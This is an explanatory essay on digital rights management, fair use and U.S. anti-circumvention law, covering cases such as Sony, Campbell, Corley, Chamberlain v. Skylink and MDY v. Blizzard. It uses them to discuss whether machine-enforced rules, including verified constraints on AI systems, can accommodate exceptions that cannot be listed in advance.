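# Digital rights management, fair use and what they teach about exceptions in machine-enforced rules

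## Copyright exceptions and machine enforcement

Digital rights management (DRM) is software and hardware that permits or blocks particular uses of a film, book, song or program according to its publisher's rules. For example, it can stop a DVD from being copied to a hard drive or a library e-book from opening after the loan ends. From the late 1990s, legislators in the United States, Europe and elsewhere backed these locks with laws against getting around them. The locks and laws conflicted with copyright's older exceptions to owners' rights. The broadest American exception, fair use, has no fixed boundaries. Courts decide whether a particular act of copying was fair, usually long after it happened, so they have nothing to judge if a lock prevented the copying.

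People who want to put mathematically provable limits on AI systems face a similar difficulty, because a limit that always holds also holds when there should be an exception. This kind of problem arose in copyright about 25 years earlier, where it affected users, led to lawsuits and prompted several attempts to fix it.

### What copyright forbids

Copyright gives an owner a short list of exclusive rights, and anyone may use the work in ways the list doesn't cover. The U.S. Supreme Court listed five rights in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984): copying the work, adapting it, distributing copies to the public, performing it publicly and displaying it publicly. Someone who does one of these things without permission infringes the copyright, and the owner can ask a court for damages, the infringer's profits, destruction of the copies and an order against further infringement.

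Fair use is the main exception. American judges developed it over more than a century before Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976 as section 107, which the U.S. Code prints as *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2008). A court deciding whether a use was fair has to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
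2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Congress assigned no weights to the fair use factors and set no threshold. The House committee responsible for the section wrote that "no generally applicable definition is possible" and that courts had to stay free to adapt the doctrine case by case.

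### Home taping and a rude parody

*Sony* began in 1976, when Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a recorder that let people tape television programmes at home. The studios wanted money from Sony and an injunction that would either end sales of the machine or force Sony to make it incapable of recording copyrighted broadcasts. They asked for nothing from the viewers who did the taping. The trial court ruled for Sony in 1979, an appeals court ruled for the studios in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984 by five votes to four.

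The majority held that unauthorised "time-shifting", taping a programme to watch it once later and then erase it, was fair use. Most video recorder owners taped for this purpose, which was private and noncommercial. They copied whole programmes, which normally counts against the copier, but the broadcaster had already invited them to watch all of it free. The studios admitted that they had suffered no harm so far, and the trial court had found their predictions of harm speculative. In Sony's survey, 81.9% of owners watched as much ordinary television as before, or more.

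The injunction sought in the Betamax case is the part of the case closest to DRM. The trial court refused it because the Betamax also had uses that nobody objected to. One educational station in Los Angeles published a guide to 107 programmes in spring 1978 and allowed some home taping of 62 of them. Fred Rogers, who made the children's programme *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, testified that he had no objection to home taping. A recorder incapable of taping copyrighted broadcasts would have blocked these recordings too. The Court's finding of fair use covered taping a programme and later erasing it, but not keeping it in a collection. Even a more sophisticated recorder could not have applied that distinction, because nobody can be sure when the tape starts which of these the viewer will do.

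The U.S. Supreme Court case *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) concerned a commercial parody of Roy Orbison's 1964 song "Oh, Pretty Woman" by the rap group 2 Live Crew. In July 1989 the group's manager sent the lyrics and recording to the publisher that owned the original song's copyright, and offered credit and a fee. The publisher refused permission, but the group released the parody that summer anyway. The publisher sued almost a year later, after nearly a quarter of a million copies had sold.

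An appeals court held that a commercial use was presumptively unfair and that the group had taken the "heart" of the original. All nine justices disagreed. Under the first factor, they asked whether the new song was "transformative", meaning that it added new expression or a new message rather than merely replacing the original. They held that the more transformative a work is, the less its commercial character matters. The second factor was little help, since parodists nearly always copy well-known creative works. On the third, a parody has to take enough for listeners to recognise its target, and the recognisable part tends to be the heart. On the fourth, the only harm that counts is substitution, so copyright does not recognise the harm done by a parody so harsh that nobody wants the original any more. The publisher's refusal of permission did not count against the group, because fair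 use does not require permission.

In *Campbell*, the Court declined to presume that parodies are fair use. It sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the group had repeated Orbison's bass riff too often and whether the song had damaged the market for a non-parodic rap version.

The cases also show that the amount copied does little by itself to determine whether a use is fair. Viewers could tape entire programmes. But the magazine *The Nation* lost an earlier case, which the justices discussed in *Campbell*, after printing some 300 words from President Ford's forthcoming memoirs, because those words were the most valuable part of the book.

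### The user acts first

Both disputes followed the same order. People decided for themselves that they could copy, and did. The copyright owner found out and chose whether to sue, and whom. A judge then weighed the factors, using surveys, sales figures and testimony that mostly didn't exist when the copying took place. Much copying never reaches a judge. The law professors Burk and Cohen (2001) note in *Fair Use Infrastructure for Rights Management Systems* that few litigated cases have involved private, noncommercial defendants.

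Fair use is a defence, so a commercial defendant generally has to produce the evidence for it. Wrongly guessing that a use is fair can cost a lot of money, and so can guessing correctly, because the defendant still has to pay to fight the lawsuit. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal research tool on material from Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters, which had refused it a licence. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, as the law firm Stevens & Lee recounts in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. In 2023 the judge held that fair use was a question for a jury, but in February 2025 the same judge rejected the defence outright. An appeals court agreed in September 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ross had by then been closed for five years and had blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

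In exchange, the user can go ahead without first persuading an owner or an official. 2 Live Crew would have had no parody to defend if the publisher's refusal had physically prevented the group from making one. The justices in *Campbell* were wary of blocking speech even when a parodist has gone beyond fair use. They suggested that an automatic injunction does not always best serve copyright's goals, and that the owner may have to settle for damages.

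### What fair use is for

Burk and Cohen assign fair use three jobs, and a lock interferes with each in a different way.

One purpose of fair use is to protect speech. Copyright restrains people from repeating someone else's words, which is in tension with the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free expression. Fair use is a "safety valve" that leaves room for criticism, comment, parody and news reporting. It does little to protect critics if the person they are criticizing controls whether they can use it, as a publisher does when it sets the rules of a DRM system.

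Fair use's second job is to correct market failure, which comes in two kinds. In the first, a use is worth something, but less than the trouble of finding the owner and negotiating a licence, and fair use lets it go ahead. DRM that sells permission at a click removes most of that trouble, so it might be a reason to shrink fair use if this were the only kind of failure. But the difficulty of getting a licence can't explain *Campbell*, where the group had found the owner, offered to pay and been turned down. Burk and Cohen therefore add a second kind, in which much of the benefit goes to people other than the copier. A critical review, for example, informs readers who never pay the reviewer for it. Even if a licence is easy to request, the reviewer won't offer what the review is worth to everyone, and the owner of the criticised work has every reason to refuse.

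Finally, fair use adapts copyright to new technology. A programmer who wants to write software that works with someone else's program often has to decompile it, which means turning the machine code back into something readable, and this makes a copy. Courts have held such copies fair, because otherwise a copyright in one program would give its owner control over technical standards that copyright doesn't cover. Fair use also mattered for new hardware in *Sony*. Because time-shifting was fair, the Betamax had a substantial lawful use, and selling it did not make Sony liable for what some buyers did. (The Court has since limited suppliers' liability further. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, in March 2026 the Court cleared an internet provider that had neither induced its customers' infringement nor tailored its service to it.) The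 legislators who drafted the statute had not anticipated either use, so they could not have put them on a list of exceptions.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes its conditions beforehand, such as no more than 250 words or no one under 18, so applying it only requires checking whether they hold. A standard gives the decision-maker considerations to weigh in a judgement on all the facts. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they misfire in cases their drafters didn't think of. Standards handle odd cases better but take more work to apply, and their results can be hard to predict, as the judge's two rulings in the Ross case showed.

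Fair use is a standard, but the same committee report that calls it undefinable also contains a set of rules for classroom photocopying, which groups representing teachers, authors and publishers negotiated in March 1976. As reproduced in the U.S. Code, the rules let a teacher hand out a complete poem of under 250 words, or a prose excerpt of up to 1,000 words or a tenth of the work, whichever is less, with a limit of nine such handouts per course per term. A photocopier with a word counter could enforce most of this. It could not easily apply the spontaneity requirement, which is itself a standard and requires that the teacher had the idea so close to the class that waiting for permission would be unreasonable. The negotiators also stated that their numbers were a minimum, and that copying beyond them might still be fair.

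In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports, a federal judge held that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not. Both involved copying whole books. They differed in where the copies came from and what they were for, which a program that only counted copied words would miss.

### Locks in place of lawsuits

Copyright law has traditionally relied on penalties after an infringement, whereas preventive enforcement makes the forbidden act impossible. A driver who speeds on the way to hospital can explain the reason to a magistrate afterwards, but a device that limits the car's speed prevents speeding whatever the reason.

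DRM enforces copyright preventively. Typically the publisher encrypts the work and gives the keys only to approved devices or programs, on terms that limit what they may do with the decrypted work. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects this arrangement by banning both getting past such a lock and supplying the tools to do so. Burk and Cohen point out that a publisher can use a lock to require permission and a fee for any use at all, including uses of works whose copyright has expired. The publisher writes the rule, the machine applies it, and the state penalises whoever gets past the machine, but nobody weighs the four fair use factors. Burk and Cohen write that technical standards "become a type of law", with private companies as the legislators.

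Defenders of the ban answer that owners may lock up their property, and that no one has a right to break into a house to read a public-domain document inside. Burk and Cohen reply with the history of barbed wire. When ranchers fenced the American West, legislators penalised people who cut lawful fences, but they also penalised people who fenced off public land. The 1998 Act has only the first kind of penalty. Burk and Cohen are right about the imbalance, but the comparison makes their remedy look a little more workable than it is. Fair use has no boundary that can be surveyed like that of public land, so a ban on fencing it off would be much harder to obey.

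### The same question for AI

A verified constraint is a limit on an AI system's actions that someone has proved to hold, given a stated model of the world. It has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of what the system must or must not cause. The *verifier* checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

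Suppose an AI system runs a hospital's drug cabinet under a specification that limits how much morphine each patient can receive in a day. The world model covers the stock, the patients and the doses each has already had, and the verifier confirms that no sequence of requests can take anyone over the limit. Then a dying patient who has built up a tolerance needs more. A doctor bound by the same written policy would break it and defend the decision afterwards, but the cabinet stays shut. Its designers can add an exception for palliative care, which will help similar patients but won't cover the next case they haven't foreseen.

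Both subjects raise the question of whether a rule that a machine enforces can keep exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Burk and Cohen doubted that it could for fair use. They wrote that coding the full range of outcomes would take "a bewildering degree of complexity and an impossible level of prescience". Complexity is less of a barrier now, because language models can apply loosely worded criteria to facts described in ordinary prose, which no software could do in 2001. Prescience is still a barrier, because even a system that weighed the fair use factors as well as a judge would have to guess, at the moment of copying, what the user will do with the copy and how the copying will affect sales.

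## How a DRM system decides what a user may do

A DRM system has to answer a request while the user waits. *The Technical and Legal Dangers of Code-Based Fair Use Enforcement* (Erickson and Mulligan, 2004) describes a general model of this process. Erickson was a Hewlett-Packard researcher who had designed an online service for copyright permissions, and Mulligan ran a technology law clinic at Berkeley. Commercial systems tended to combine some of the model's parts, but most followed the same pattern.

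### One request, step by step

The model has two central parts. The *enforcement point* sits inside the program that plays or displays the work, and it permits or blocks each act. The *decision point* works out from the publisher's rules whether to permit the act. Suppose someone rents a film online for two days and presses play:

1. The viewer already has the film as an encrypted file. It doesn't matter where the file came from, because nobody can watch it without the key.
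2. The enforcement point intercepts the command to play and looks for an existing permission. If there is none, it passes the request to the decision point.
3. The decision point looks for rules on the viewer's device. If it finds none, or they have expired, the software sends details of the request to a *licence server*.
4. The licence server checks the viewer's identity against a database, finds the rules for this film and confirms payment if the rules require it.
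5. The server puts the rules and the decryption key into a licence, signs it so that the device can detect tampering, and sends it back.
6. The decision point checks the signature and applies the rules. If they allow playing, the software decrypts the film and playback starts.

If a check fails, the viewer gets no usable key. At no step does anyone ask what the viewer wants the film for.

A publisher can build the rules into the player, attach them to the file or keep them on a server. The publisher can change rules on a server at any time, but can't change those in the player once it is on sale or those attached to the file once it is released. Erickson and Mulligan found that most modern systems kept the rules on a server. Encryption can also restrict what users do. If every copy has the same key, one user can pass the file to another authorised user, but the publisher can prevent this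 by tying each copy to one device, for example through its processor's serial number.

A DRM system can only control acts that its software can intercept, such as viewing, printing or copying. Early systems decrypted the file and passed it to an ordinary viewing program, and the user could then do whatever that program allowed. The industry considered this weak, but Erickson and Mulligan point out that it also allowed uses nobody had planned for, and that finer control removes this flexibility.

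### What the rules can express

Publishers can write their rules in a rights expression language, which a machine can check. The company ContentGuard developed one called XrML. According to InterPARES, an archives research project, standards groups for multimedia and e-books took XrML as the base for their own languages. ContentGuard's *eXtensible rights Markup Language (XrML) Core 2.1 Specification* (2002) builds each permission as a *grant* with up to four parts:

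- the *principal*, meaning the person or device that receives the permission, often identified by a cryptographic key;
- the *right*, which is a verb such as "play" or "print";
- the *resource*, which is the work;
- the *condition*, such as a date by which the act must be over.

The film rental would be a grant that allows the holder of a certain key to play a certain film until Sunday at midnight. A licence holds one or more grants and carries the issuer's digital signature. If a grant has no condition, the permission is unconditional, and if it has no principal, the permission applies to everybody.

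When a request arrives, an algorithm compares it with the grants and returns "yes", "no" or "maybe", which Erickson and Mulligan call permit, deny and indeterminate. An indeterminate result comes with a list of alternative conditions, at least one of which has to hold. Other software then checks these conditions, so the result doesn't leave room for judgement. The software has to treat any condition it can't interpret as unmet.

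A DRM system's refusal means only that its algorithm could not establish a permission. The publisher doesn't have to forbid anything, because the system blocks every use the grants leave out. Copyright law has the opposite default and allows any use it doesn't prohibit. The DRM system also requires the verb in the request to match the verb in the grant exactly, so permission to play a film doesn't include permission to copy ten seconds of it.

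### The lock on a DVD

The Content Scramble System (CSS), the lock on commercial DVDs, is much simpler than this. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described it in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001). Film studios were reluctant to sell digital films that anyone could copy perfectly, so they enlisted electronics and computer companies, which developed CSS in 1996, and began selling DVDs the following year. The disc holds an encrypted film, and each licensed player contains keys that decrypt it. The player shows the film but gives the viewer no way to copy it.

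CSS needs no licence server, because the same rules apply to every viewer. The studios set those rules through a contract with the manufacturers. To obtain player keys, a manufacturer had to agree to keep them secret and to prevent data from passing from the DVD drive to an internal recording device. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses CSS, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* that a manufacturer may not sell a product that lets users turn off any of its protections.

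A Norwegian teenager and two people he had met online broke CSS in September 1999, and within months a program that removed it was widely available. The studios successfully sued a magazine publisher who had posted the program on his website. Licensed players still had no copy function, so CSS continued to restrict people who used only shop-bought equipment.

### Making the device obey

Player software runs on the user's own computer, where the user can normally alter any program. For this reason, the Princeton computer scientist Felten distinguishes DRM from ordinary security in *Digital Rights Management / DMCA Anti-Circumvention*. Ordinary security protects a device's owner from attackers, whereas DRM treats the owner as the attacker.

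Trusted computing is a set of hardware features that can make a computer follow someone else's rules. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, written for the digital rights group EFF, describes four of them:

- *Memory curtaining* prevents programs, including the operating system, from reading another program's protected memory.
- *Secure input and output* protects the path from the keyboard to a program and from the program to the screen, which defeats software that records the screen.
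- *Sealed storage* encrypts data so that only a chosen program on a particular computer can decrypt it.
- *Remote attestation* lets a computer prove to a distant server which software it is running.

Sealing and attestation both depend on a way to identify programs. *A Trusted Open Platform* (England, Lampson and colleagues, 2003) describes a Microsoft design that identifies each program by a *hash*, a number calculated from its code. Changing a single bit of the code produces an unrelated hash. The hardware records the hash of the operating system's core as it starts, and the core then records the hash of each program. To seal a secret, the system encrypts it together with the hash of the program that may read it. Any other program that tries to read it gets an error. For attestation, the system signs the program's hash with a key belonging to that computer, and the server checks the signature.

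A licence server can use attestation to refuse keys to an altered player. If the owner alters the player after receiving a key, sealed storage prevents the altered player from reading the key. The owner can still change the software, but the changed version can't play the film.

England and colleagues mostly had other uses in mind, such as protecting someone's home finances from viruses. Schoen accepts these benefits, but objects that attestation detects changes by the owner just as well as changes by a virus. For example, some banks' websites once required Microsoft's browser. Customers with other browsers got in by setting them to identify as Microsoft's, which attestation would have prevented.

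Schoen's remedy in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* was to let only the owner make the computer send an inaccurate attestation. Owners could still find out whether a virus had altered their machines. The companies behind trusted computing resisted the idea. The override would have given every owner a way to make exceptions, but it would have worked equally well for a teacher and a film pirate, and licence servers could no longer have relied on any attestation.

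### What survives in streaming and e-books

Streaming services still use most of the 2004 model. A *content decryption module* in the browser or operating system now handles the user's side. Fora Soft, a video software company, lists Widevine, PlayReady and FairPlay among the systems that use such modules. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026), a specification from the web's main standards body, defines how a web page connects the module to a licence server. The module produces a licence request. The page sends it to the server and passes back a licence that contains the keys.

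The keys stop working when the licence expires or when another requirement, such as copy protection on the connection to the screen, is not met. W3C advises services to encrypt resolutions with different keys when different rules apply to them, so that a device can receive the key to the standard picture without the key to the sharper one.

W3C's specification does not include a shared rights language like XrML, and each DRM system writes its usage rules in its own licence format. Library e-books also still use licences that expire on a set date.

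### A lecturer wants 40 seconds

Suppose a film lecturer owns a DVD and wants to save a 40-second scene on a laptop, to compare it with a scene from another film in a class on editing. A licensed DVD player has no copy command, so the lecturer can't make the request. In a system with a decision point, the lecturer can try to copy the scene, but the algorithm refuses because it finds permission to play the scene and none to copy it.

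A publisher could write a grant that permits the lecturer's use. XrML can limit a grant to people whom a trusted body has certified as having some property, such as being a teacher. It also allows new verbs and conditions, so a publisher could define "copy an excerpt" and a limit of 40 seconds. Erickson and Mulligan complain that rights languages let only the copyright holder express rights. This is a bigger obstacle for the lecturer than limited vocabulary, because the grant exists only if the publisher chooses to write it.

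Even a generous publisher's rule would depend on whether the user is a teacher and how many seconds they use, whereas a court would weigh the four fair use factors. The table compares the facts a DRM system could hold about the lecturer's request with the additional facts a court would need.

| Fair use factor | Facts the system can hold | Further facts the factor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | The account, the device, the command to copy, perhaps a certificate that the user teaches | What the lecturer will do with the clip, and whether the class will analyse it |
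| Nature of the work | The title and any label the publisher has attached | How creative the film is |
| Amount taken | The start and end times, which show that 40 seconds is about 0.6% of a two-hour film | Whether the scene is the heart of the film, and how much of it the lesson needs |
| Effect on the market | The price, and whether this user has paid | Whether such clips replace sales or licences |

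The publisher could close some of these gaps by labelling the film as fiction, or by using an AI model to estimate how important the scene is. The software could prompt the lecturer for the clip's purpose, but someone planning to use it in an advertisement could also type "teaching".

Checking the answer would mean finding out who the user is, where they work and what they do with the clip. Felten writes that there is no "judge on a chip", and that even a rough approximation of fair use requires information about the user and the circumstances. Exceptions built into DRM therefore tend to be too broad, too narrow or both. For example, a 40-second allowance for certified teachers would let a teacher copy a clip for an advertisement but stop a critic from copying one for a review.

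More accurate exceptions would also reduce users' privacy. Copyright owners once couldn't see what people did with books and tapes at home, and Erickson and Mulligan say this led to "a peace of sorts" between copyright and privacy. A DRM system that tried to verify the lecturer's purpose would end that peace.

### Who writes the rules

In the late 1990s the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Joel Reidenberg argued that the design of software regulates people much as law does. Burk and Cohen, who build on their work, compare software limits with physical ones. People can't get into a system without its password or change a read-only file, just as they can't walk through a wall. But somebody chose to require the password and could have chosen otherwise, so whoever designs a system has power over the people who use it. Reidenberg also examined how governments can use this power by steering technical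 standards towards public goals.

In a DRM system the copyright owner decides what users may do, and so acts as a private legislator. The owner's rules can depart far from copyright law. DVD region codes, for example, stop a player sold in one part of the world from playing discs sold in another. The DVD Copy Control Association explains that a film may be ready for release on disc in the United States while it is only just opening in Tokyo's cinemas. Enforcing a release schedule is a reasonable commercial aim, but playing a lawfully bought disc at home isn't one of the acts that copyright reserves to the owner.

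Burk and Cohen point out that courts refuse to enforce contract terms that are unconscionable or contrary to public policy. They would treat a DRM rule that imposes such a term as equally void, even if DRM rules are seen as a contract that the buyer accepts along with the film. That seems right in principle, but it would help the user less than the same ruling on a contract. Someone who thinks a contract term is void can ignore it and defend the decision if the other side sues. If a court declared the ban on copying clips void, the lecturer's DVD player would still have no copy button. Somebody would have to change the player, or the law would have to let the lecturer get past the lock.

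### Red lights

Erickson and Mulligan argue that preventing people from breaking a rule would cause trouble even if fair use were not vague and publishers were not self-interested. Their example is a red traffic light. Nearly everyone agrees with the rule that drivers must stop, and a machine can easily detect a red light, but drivers sometimes have a good reason to go through one, such as avoiding a collision.

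A barrier that physically stopped everyone at a red light would, like a speed limiter in a car, allow no excuses, so it would make the rule stricter than it is now. Authorities instead use cameras to detect breaches automatically and then issue fines. Drivers can contest the fines, so people still judge the excuses.

Prevention is sometimes justified despite this drawback. Many railways have automatic brakes that stop a train if it passes a red signal, because drivers seldom have a good reason to pass one and a collision can kill hundreds of people. A signaller can still authorise a driver to pass a signal that has failed. The red-light argument is therefore strongest where breaches are often justified and a court can put right most of the harm from unjustified ones.

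The lecturer's clip fits that description, but the studios feared what Felten calls "break once, infringe anywhere", meaning that one person who extracts a film can share it with the whole internet. Awarding damages against that person would not get the film back. This is the best argument for prevention, but it holds only if the lock stops the person who would share the film. Felten thought that a moderately skilled user could defeat DRM with moderate effort. If so, the lock mainly stops people who don't try to break it, including most lecturers.

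Erickson and Mulligan also argue that prevention would stop fair use from adapting to new technology, because courts have extended fair use by ruling on things people were already doing. A lock that allowed only uses courts had already approved would have blocked home taping before the Supreme Court could find it fair.

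## Whether fair use excuses breaking a lock

The lecturer could download a program that removes the DVD's lock and then copy the 40 seconds. If the studio sued for copyright infringement, the lecturer would have a good chance of winning on fair use. But the studio could instead sue the lecturer for breaking the lock, which American courts have mostly treated as a separate wrong.

### What the treaty required

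The rule against breaking locks comes from the 1996 Copyright Treaty of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Article 11 requires member countries to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against circumvention. It covers locks that authors use in exercising their rights and that restrict acts neither authorised by the author nor "permitted by law".

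American law permits fair use, so Congress could arguably have satisfied Article 11 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty while letting people break locks for fair uses. The argument is stronger for people who break locks than for those who supply the tools, because the same program can serve both fair users and pirates. In 1998 Congress chose a broader ban that covered both breaking locks and supplying the tools.

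### What section 1201 bans

The statute distinguishes access locks, which stop people from opening or playing a work without the owner's authority, from copy locks, which let them open the work but not copy it. A password on a music service is an access lock. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, section 1201 contains three bans, and officials can grant exemptions from only one.

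| Provision | What it bans | Can officials grant exemptions? |
|---|---|---|
| 1201(a)(1) | Getting past an access lock | Yes, every three years |
| 1201(a)(2) | Making or supplying tools for getting past access locks | No |
| 1201(b)(1) | Making or supplying tools for getting past copy locks | No |

The law doesn't ban getting past a copy lock. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that what people do afterwards may still infringe copyright. Someone who defeats a copy lock without help and then makes a copy that counts as fair use therefore breaks no law. This doesn't help the lecturer, because the lock on a DVD controls both access and copying.

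Under section 1201, a tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for circumvention. In *Sony*, the Betamax's lawful uses protected its manufacturer, but under section 1201 a program designed mainly to unlock DVDs is illegal even if every buyer makes only fair-use copies.

The section's permanent exceptions are narrow. A nonprofit library may break an access lock to decide whether to buy a work, but only if it can't reasonably get an identical copy in another form. A programmer may break one to make an independent program work with the locked one. An encryption researcher must first make a good-faith effort to get permission, and a security tester needs authorisation from whoever owns or operates the computer. None of them covers breaking a lock to use a film clip in a review, a parody or a lesson.

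Programmers, encryption researchers and security testers may also make the tools they need to open the lock. Libraries may open it but may not make tools for doing so.

### A defence to a different claim

The appeals court in New York has rejected the argument that fair use excuses breaking a lock (Newman, 2001). The argument rests on section 1201(c)(1), which leaves unaffected all "defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use" and so seems to protect the lecturer. The magazine publisher Eric Corley relied on it in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley*, when the film studios sued over DeCSS, the program that removed the lock from DVDs.

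Newman's answer depends on what the copyright owner has to prove. In an infringement case, the owner must show that the defendant did something copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying the work, and fair use makes that act lawful. In a circumvention case, the owner need only show that the defendant got past an access lock without authority. What the defendant did with the film afterwards isn't part of the claim, so fair use is not a defence. Similarly, someone who breaks into an archive to photocopy a page may have a defence to infringement but not to burglary.

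On this reading, the clause still prevents a studio from arguing that a clip can't be fair use because the lecturer broke a lock to get it. Newman also pointed to the library exception, since Congress would hardly have written such a limited permission if a general clause already excused every circumvention for fair use.

Corley also argued that people who buy a DVD have the copyright owner's authority to watch it, and so don't need further permission to unlock it. Newman replied that authority to watch a film doesn't include authority to decrypt it. On that reading, people had no lawful way to play the DVDs they owned on computers running Linux, because nobody then made a licensed DVD player for that operating system.

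### Programs that copy DVDs

Eight studios brought the DeCSS case in January 2000. In the trial ruling, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, Kaplan (2000) ordered Corley not to post the program or knowingly link to sites that offered it. Kaplan accepted that the defendants had raised "a legitimate concern" about fair use (quoted in Seltzer, 2005, *Internet Law 2005*). But the program's value to fair users did not affect whether posting it was illegal.

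Kaplan argued on practical grounds that DeCSS could spread across the internet as easily as the films. A publisher could usually trace pirated books back to a printing press, but everyone who received DeCSS could pass it on, so stopping the first person to share it would achieve little.

Newman upheld the order, and his opinion is the leading decision on locks and fair use. But he noted that Corley was not making fair use of any film, and that the evidence about people who did want to was "scanty".

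321 Studios had a more sympathetic product. Its DVD-X Copy program unlocked a disc, made a backup on a blank one and then deleted the data it had stored on the computer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *321 Studios v. Metro Goldwyn Mayer Studios, Inc* (2004). The company asked the court to declare this lawful. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge Bans Copying Software for DVDs* that the company's lawyers argued that people who buy DVDs have a right to make backups.

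Judge Illston ruled for the studios in February 2004. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2004) noted that the ruling relied heavily on Corley's case. The programmer Finkelstein highlighted the ruling's central holding, that customers' lawful use of their copies was no defence for the company that sold the software. 321 had seven days to remove the unlocking feature or stop selling the program. Its founder complained that backing up a film was no different from copying a music CD for personal use, according to Pinsent Masons' *Movie industry wins DVD copying software case*. The comparison may be right about fair use, but ordinary CDs had no access lock to break.

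RealNetworks took a more cautious approach. It held a licence for the DVD lock, and its RealDVD program saved films to the buyer's hard drive in encrypted form, which made the copies harder to share. In August 2009 another federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the company. The judge accepted that backing up one's own DVD might well be fair use, but held that supplying a tool for it was still illegal. The case shows that the tool bans can apply even when a company has tried to prevent piracy.

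### A garage door

A court read the Act differently in a dispute over garage door openers. Chamberlain sold openers with remote controls that sent a constantly changing code. Skylink sold a universal remote that worked with them. Chamberlain argued that its openers contained copyrighted software, that the changing code was an access lock on that software, and that Skylink's remote was a circumvention tool. If Chamberlain was right, people who bought a replacement remote could break federal law by opening their own garages.

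The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly hears patent cases, ruled for Skylink on 31 August 2004, as Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Addresses Controversial Issue in DMCA* reports. Under the court's test, quoted in Patently-O's *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004), a copyright owner must show "a reasonable relationship" between the circumvention and a use that copyright law lets the owner control. Chamberlain lost because opening a garage door doesn't infringe anyone's copyright.

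The court gave several reasons for requiring this link. Without it, copyright owners could use locks to prohibit fair uses even when they had no infringement to fear. Manufacturers could use copyrighted software to keep competitors from selling compatible parts. Switching off a burglar alarm in a house that contained copyrighted books might break the Act. The court also thought a freestanding right to control access would reduce fair use, which section 1201(c)(1) was supposed to leave unchanged.

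The ruling helps the homeowner more than the lecturer. The court wrote that people who use a tool that facilitates infringement may be liable "whether they infringe or not". A program that unlocks DVDs makes infringement easier, even if the lecturer uses it only to copy a short clip for a class.

### A program that plays games

In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (Callahan, 2010), the appeals court for the western states refused to require a link to infringement. The case concerned Glider, a program that played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft while the user was away. Blizzard, which ran the game, wrote software called Warden to detect such programs and disconnect their users. MDY, Glider's maker, altered Glider to hide it from Warden. By September 2008, MDY had sold 120,000 licences and taken in $3.5 million.

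Callahan found that Glider infringed no copyright. It didn't copy or alter the game, and players who used it broke only their contract with Blizzard. Under the test from the garage door case, that would have defeated the claim under section 1201. But MDY still lost under the ban on tools for access locks, because Warden controlled access to the live game on Blizzard's servers. (It wasn't liable for access to the code on players' own computers, which they could open without encountering Warden.)

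The decision rests mainly on the wording of the statute. The ban on tools for breaking copy locks refers to the rights of a copyright owner, while the bans concerning access locks refer only to a protected work. Congress also listed unscrambling as an example of circumvention, although someone who unscrambles a film just to watch it may not infringe any copyright. Callahan added that companies that charge for online films need a remedy against people who watch without paying, and that they would lose it if they had to show infringement.

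These are good arguments about what Congress wrote. Callahan also argues that exemptions would be unnecessary if section 1201 required a link to infringement. That argument is weaker because, under the Federal Circuit's approach, someone who used a tool that enables infringement for a fair purpose could still be liable, and an exemption would protect that person.

The two courts disagreed about what an owner must prove. They did not decide whether fair use itself could be a defence to circumvention, because neither Skylink nor MDY had relied on it. Newman's reading of section 1201(c)(1) goes more directly against the lecturer, although that case was also about supplying a tool.

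### Free speech

If fair use protects free speech, as Burk and Cohen argue, a law that blocks fair use might violate the First Amendment. Newman avoided most of this question in Corley's case, but noted that the Supreme Court had never held that the Constitution requires fair use.

Two people who wanted to break locks themselves then brought a broader challenge. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, looked for security flaws in widely used systems. Andrew Huang wanted to use and sell a device for saving and editing high-definition video streams. Their lawyers at EFF objected that for 25 years people had needed to petition the Copyright Office before exercising fair use rights in locked works. They asked the court to strike down the bans concerning access locks altogether.

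The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to strike down section 1201 in August 2024. Pillard (2024), in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, explained that courts strike down an entire law for restricting too much speech only if its unconstitutional applications greatly outweigh its lawful ones. Most of what section 1201 bans is conduct other than speech, such as hacking into a music service, permanently keeping a rented film or unlocking a smart alarm clock to repair it. Pillard compared the ban to a trespass law, which remains valid even though protesters sometimes trespass to be heard.

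The challengers also argued that the exemption procedure made the Librarian of Congress, who grants the exemptions, a censor. Pillard disagreed, because the procedure applies to people who repair medical scanners as well as to film-makers and does not necessarily involve expression. She contrasted it with a city's permit system for newspaper racks, which the Supreme Court had allowed publishers to challenge because every rack distributes speech.

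The breadth of section 1201 thus helped to save it in *Green*, because the statute also covers acts that aren't speech, such as repairing an alarm clock. Such repairs are lawful, and the risk of blocking lawful acts had troubled the court in the garage door case.

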